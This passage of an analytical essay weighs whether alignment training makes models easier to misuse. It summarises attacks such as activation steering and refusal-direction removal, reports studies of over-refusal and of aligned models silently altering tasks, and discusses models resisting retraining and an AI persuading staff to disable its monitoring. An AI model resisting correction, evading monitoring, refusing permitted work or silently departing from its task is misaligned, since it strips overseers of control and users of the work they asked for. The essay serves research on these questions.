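Friederich worries about systems that obey bad people, while West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, worry that "more virtuous AI may be more easily made vicious." West and Aydin argue that a model can't know what is good without knowing what is bad. The more cleanly training separates the two, the easier it may be to reverse the model's behaviour along that one dimension while leaving its abilities intact.

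Activation steering is the clearest example of how alignment can make a model easier to misuse. The model's activations before a favourable answer about Vladimir Putin differ from those before a neutral one by roughly the same vector, whatever the question. An attacker can add that vector to the model's activations to get propaganda. West and Aydin expect this to work better in a strongly aligned model, because its good and bad states are further apart relative to the variation within each.

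In a simplified example, a model might give a bad answer whenever its position on a line is above 0. In a strongly aligned model, the positions for good answers average −3 and those for bad answers +3, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 6, the distance between the averages, turns about 99.9% of the good answers bad. In a weakly aligned model with averages of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 2, the matching shift of 2 raises the share of bad answers only from 31% to 69%. However, the attacker has to shift the strongly aligned model three times as far, which could do more damage to its other abilities.

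West and Aydin's second example is jailbreaking. They cite research suggesting that if a model has any tendency to misbehave, a long enough prompt can amplify it. More alignment training shrinks the tendency but may sharpen the distinction between good and bad behavior that the prompt exploits.

An attacker could also leave the model alone and use a second one to rewrite its answers with the opposite slant. A well-aligned model will readily correct biased text, and the attacker could train the second model on those corrections in reverse. Nothing inside the aligned model can stop this. But rewriting can only change the slant of an answer, not supply technical details that the model withheld, so this attack is more relevant to propaganda than to weapons.

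### Does the evidence on refusal support the paradox?

One of the paradox's premises looks sound, since a capable model can know both sides of a moral distinction very well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test of obvious misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. However, a model can identify bad behaviour in a test without adopting it.

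Research on the refusal direction shows that a small edit can undo a large part of safety training, which supports a weaker claim than West and Aydin's. A model without refusals does what people ask, good or bad, much as a helpful-only model does, but it has not acquired opposite values. To support the paradox, researchers would have to find that better safety training leaves a model easier to corrupt than worse training would have. Young instead found that the newer models refused more to begin with but were not consistently easier to edit.

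*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly, using an attack that exploits a model's own judgement of what is harmful. Across 30 open-weight models, those better at recognising harmful requests were also more vulnerable to the attack (correlation 0.80). Many of the models that were worse at this were older or smaller, such as the Llama 2 family, so general ability could explain much of the correlation.

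To isolate the cause, the researchers trained two versions of each of four models, rewarding one for judging the safety of requests correctly and the other at random. The table shows how accurately each version judged requests and how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | Original | Rewarded for good judgement | Rewarded at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.6%, 52.3% | 67.1%, 57.1% | 65.4%, 48.9% |
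| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.5%, 82.8% | 67.0%, 84.6% | 63.3%, 81.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | 74.3%, 19.6% | 81.5%, 31.2% | 70.6%, 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4%, 81.1% | 81.9%, 90.3% | 71.0%, 24.4% |

All eight changes went in the direction the paradox predicts, and the models' scores on maths and general knowledge barely changed. This is the best evidence that better moral judgement can create a weakness. But several of the changes in judgement were tiny. Half a percentage point on this test is three requests out of 596. Judgement also can't be the main cause of vulnerability, because the weakened Llama model still judged requests better than the original Qwen2.5-3B, yet the attack succeeded less than a third as often against the Llama model.

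The experiment also tested only one attack. Plain harmful requests succeeded no more than 3% of the time against any version, so the training did not make the models easier to misuse in general. A developer who made a model worse at recognising harm to block this attack would probably lose more than they gained.

Other work suggests that some of the fragility comes from how developers write their training data. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied why refusal in a small OLMo model was so concentrated. Training examples often begin their refusals with the same few words, so they push the model's activations in similar directions. Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors is spread. For the opening words of the refusals, it is

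$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{\text{share of refusals with the most common opening word}}$$

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I'm" and 5 if the most common opening accounts for a fifth of refusals. More varied openings generally spread out the changes in the model's activations and made its refusals harder to remove. The case study covers only one billion-parameter model, but it suggests a cause that developers can fix without weakening the model's values. Coalson and Hong got a similar benefit by training several independent routes to refusal. The paradox may therefore result more from how models are currently trained than from a general law about values.

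### Can one change without the other?

Refusal removal is good evidence that safety and instruction following rely on partly separate mechanisms. Removal can also be selective. In tests from *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, removing a direction linked to safety nearly eliminated refusals on two sets of harmful requests, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests normally refused for other reasons. The researchers chose the test requests based on how one of the three models had responded, so the figures for the other two are less exact.

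Xiong and colleagues made models more compliant using only harmless data, and the models lost refusals as a side effect. In those experiments, removing safety while keeping a model helpful was easier than adding helpfulness while keeping it safe.

How separate the two are also depends on the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three raw models with 8 or 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then steered them towards refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a knowledge exam fell from about a third to between 0% and 4%, which is worse than guessing, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Accuracy hardly changed in Gemma-2-9B, and in Qwen3-8B the effect depended on which layers they steered. These tests don't show what happens when an attacker pushes a model away from refusal, but they suggest that safety and general ability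 overlap far more in some models than in others.

### The case for treating misuse separately

A developer who measures intent alignment and misuse safety separately can see which one has changed. A single alignment score can hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other. Ren and colleagues found that popular measures of human preference mostly track general capability. A new model that users prefer may be more aligned with them but no harder for the few malicious users to misuse.

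The two problems also call for different safeguards. Filters and access rules can block a dangerous answer regardless of what the model was trying to do. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) uses the term "bad principal problem" for the problem of malicious people having powerful AI aligned with them. Its proposals include government action to keep such people from developing very capable systems themselves. No training method could do this, because people who build their own model to commit a crime have no reason to train it to refuse.

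Treating alignment and safety separately also provides a backup if alignment fails. If training produces a model with subtly wrong values, a filter that doesn't depend on those values may still work.

### When narrow training spreads

The best argument against treating alignment and safety as separable comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of harmful behaviour becomes misaligned in general. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user went on to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the training examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same. The models had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant would write such code, as well as how to write it.

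*Alignment Pretraining* reports that training of this kind also substantially raised models' rates of misalignment on the paper's own questions. So a developer can't assume that training a model in a harmful skill will affect only that skill. A security company that trains a model to attack computer systems might also change how the model behaves towards its users, especially if the examples don't make the legitimate purpose clear.

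Emergent misalignment shows that training can affect both alignment and safety through something they share, perhaps the model's representation of its own character. It doesn't show that they are the same thing. Editing out refusals is a different kind of change because it doesn't require showing the model examples of harmful behaviour.

Shared causes could also work in a developer's favour. Someone who helps others because they care about people will refuse to help hurt them for the same reason, without needing a separate rule. Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that giving a model reasons helps. To teach each model to refuse, they used plain example answers, examples that included reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, or preference training on better and worse answers. Each cell below gives the success rate of a set of jailbreaks, followed by the share of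 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Model | Raw model | Plain examples | Examples with reasons | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56%, 6% | 48%, 60% | 45%, 43% | 22%, 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59%, 0% | 44%, 36% | 39%, 1% | 3%, 32% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51%, 17% | 35%, 62% | 37%, 24% | 19%, 32% |

Adding reasons to the training examples reduced over-refusal in every model, almost eliminating it in Gemma, and left resistance to these jailbreaks about the same or slightly better. The models trained with reasons could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than those trained on bare examples, though being able to give reasons does not mean a model has good values. Preference training gave much stronger protection against jailbreaks, but every model trained that way still refused about a third of the harmless requests. Preference training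 also used a different selection of training data, so its results are not strictly comparable.

### Building values in from the start

Aydin, Cyron, West and two colleagues (2025) propose a way out of Aydin and West's earlier paradox in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They blame the usual order of training, in which a model first acquires skills and only then values. They would rewrite the training text so that the model learns both together. A novel might become one narrator's account of reading it, and a forestry lesson might come from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. Simple ideas would come before hard moral problems. They expect this to make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

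They want alignment and safety to be less separable in mechanism, because an attacker can remove a property that can be separated. Current models could rewrite the text, since they behave well enough when nobody is attacking them.

Aydin and colleagues admit that the plan would require developers to commit to a set of values at the beginning and would make the finished model harder for customers to adapt to other purposes. They also offer no experiments. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering dangerous biology out of training data was hard to undo, which gives some reason to think that early choices last. But withholding facts is simpler than instilling values, and a model whose values nobody can remove would be a serious problem if those values turned out to be wrong.

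### Obedience or values of its own?

Developers have to decide how far a model should obey and how far it should act on values of its own. An obedient model leaves decisions about misuse to the people and safeguards around it. Its developer can predict and correct it more easily, and doesn't have to settle difficult moral questions on everyone's behalf. But if an attacker gets past the safeguards, the model has no values of its own that would lead it to refuse. Preventing a harm also depends on someone having foreseen it and written a rule against it, as with the warnings in Köbis and colleagues' experiments.

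A model with good values could refuse a harmful request that nobody had thought to prohibit, but those values may also interfere with legitimate work. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that aligned models silently departed from their assigned task when it conflicted with what alignment training had taught them. The effect ranged from 4 to 32 percentage points and was generally larger in models with preference training than in those trained only to imitate examples. Users can go elsewhere after an open refusal, but they may never notice a silent change to a summary or translation.

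Alignment also raises the question of whose values a model should have. *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* (Umbrello, 2026) discusses an objection from Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. The objection is that aligning a model well is insufficient if a company chose the values privately, because the public had no part in the choice. It applies to obedient models too, since someone has to choose whom they obey, but it is more pressing when a model can overrule its users.

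A more serious objection is that a model able to resist its users may also resist correction. AI safety researchers often aim for corrigibility, meaning that people can correct or shut down a system without it resisting. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that corrigibility leaves a system open to misuse, because whoever controls it can also "correct" it towards a harmful goal. They think a highly capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But that firmness would be dangerous if the agent's developer had made a mistake.

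| Situation | Fully obedient model | Model that defends its values |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with a serious crime | Helps, unless a safeguard stops it | Refuses |
| The developer finds a flaw in its values and retrains it | Accepts the change | May resist |
| A thief retrains a stolen copy | Accepts the change | May resist |

From inside the model, the developer's correction and the thief's retraining could look much the same. Whether resistance does more good than harm depends on how often each happens. Suppose a share $q$ of attempts to change the model are malicious, resisting one of those prevents harm $H$, and resisting a legitimate correction causes harm $C$. A model that can't tell them apart should resist only if

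$$qH > (1-q)C$$

If 5% of attempts to change a model are malicious, blocking all attempts is justified only if preventing a malicious change does more than 19 times as much good as blocking a legitimate correction does harm. That harm could be enormous if the model is powerful and has flawed values.

Giving a model firm rules instead of goals might reduce the danger but wouldn't remove it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the worry that an AI with long-term aims will find the nearest strategy its rules don't forbid. For example, an AI forbidden to disable its own monitoring might persuade an employee to disable it.

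Friederich would accept some loss of control. He suggests that democracies aim for AGI that respects human rights and resists takeover by any individual, even though it would not be aligned with its operators. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung more cautiously suggest studying whether a system's tendency to preserve its goals could reduce misuse without greatly raising the risk of an AI takeover.

A model could also refuse to take part in harm without trying to prevent anyone from retraining it or shutting it down. Its values would then protect against malicious users while leaving the developer able to fix mistakes. This avoids the objection about correction, but a thief could retrain the model just as easily as its developer could. Preventing that would require keeping the weights secure.
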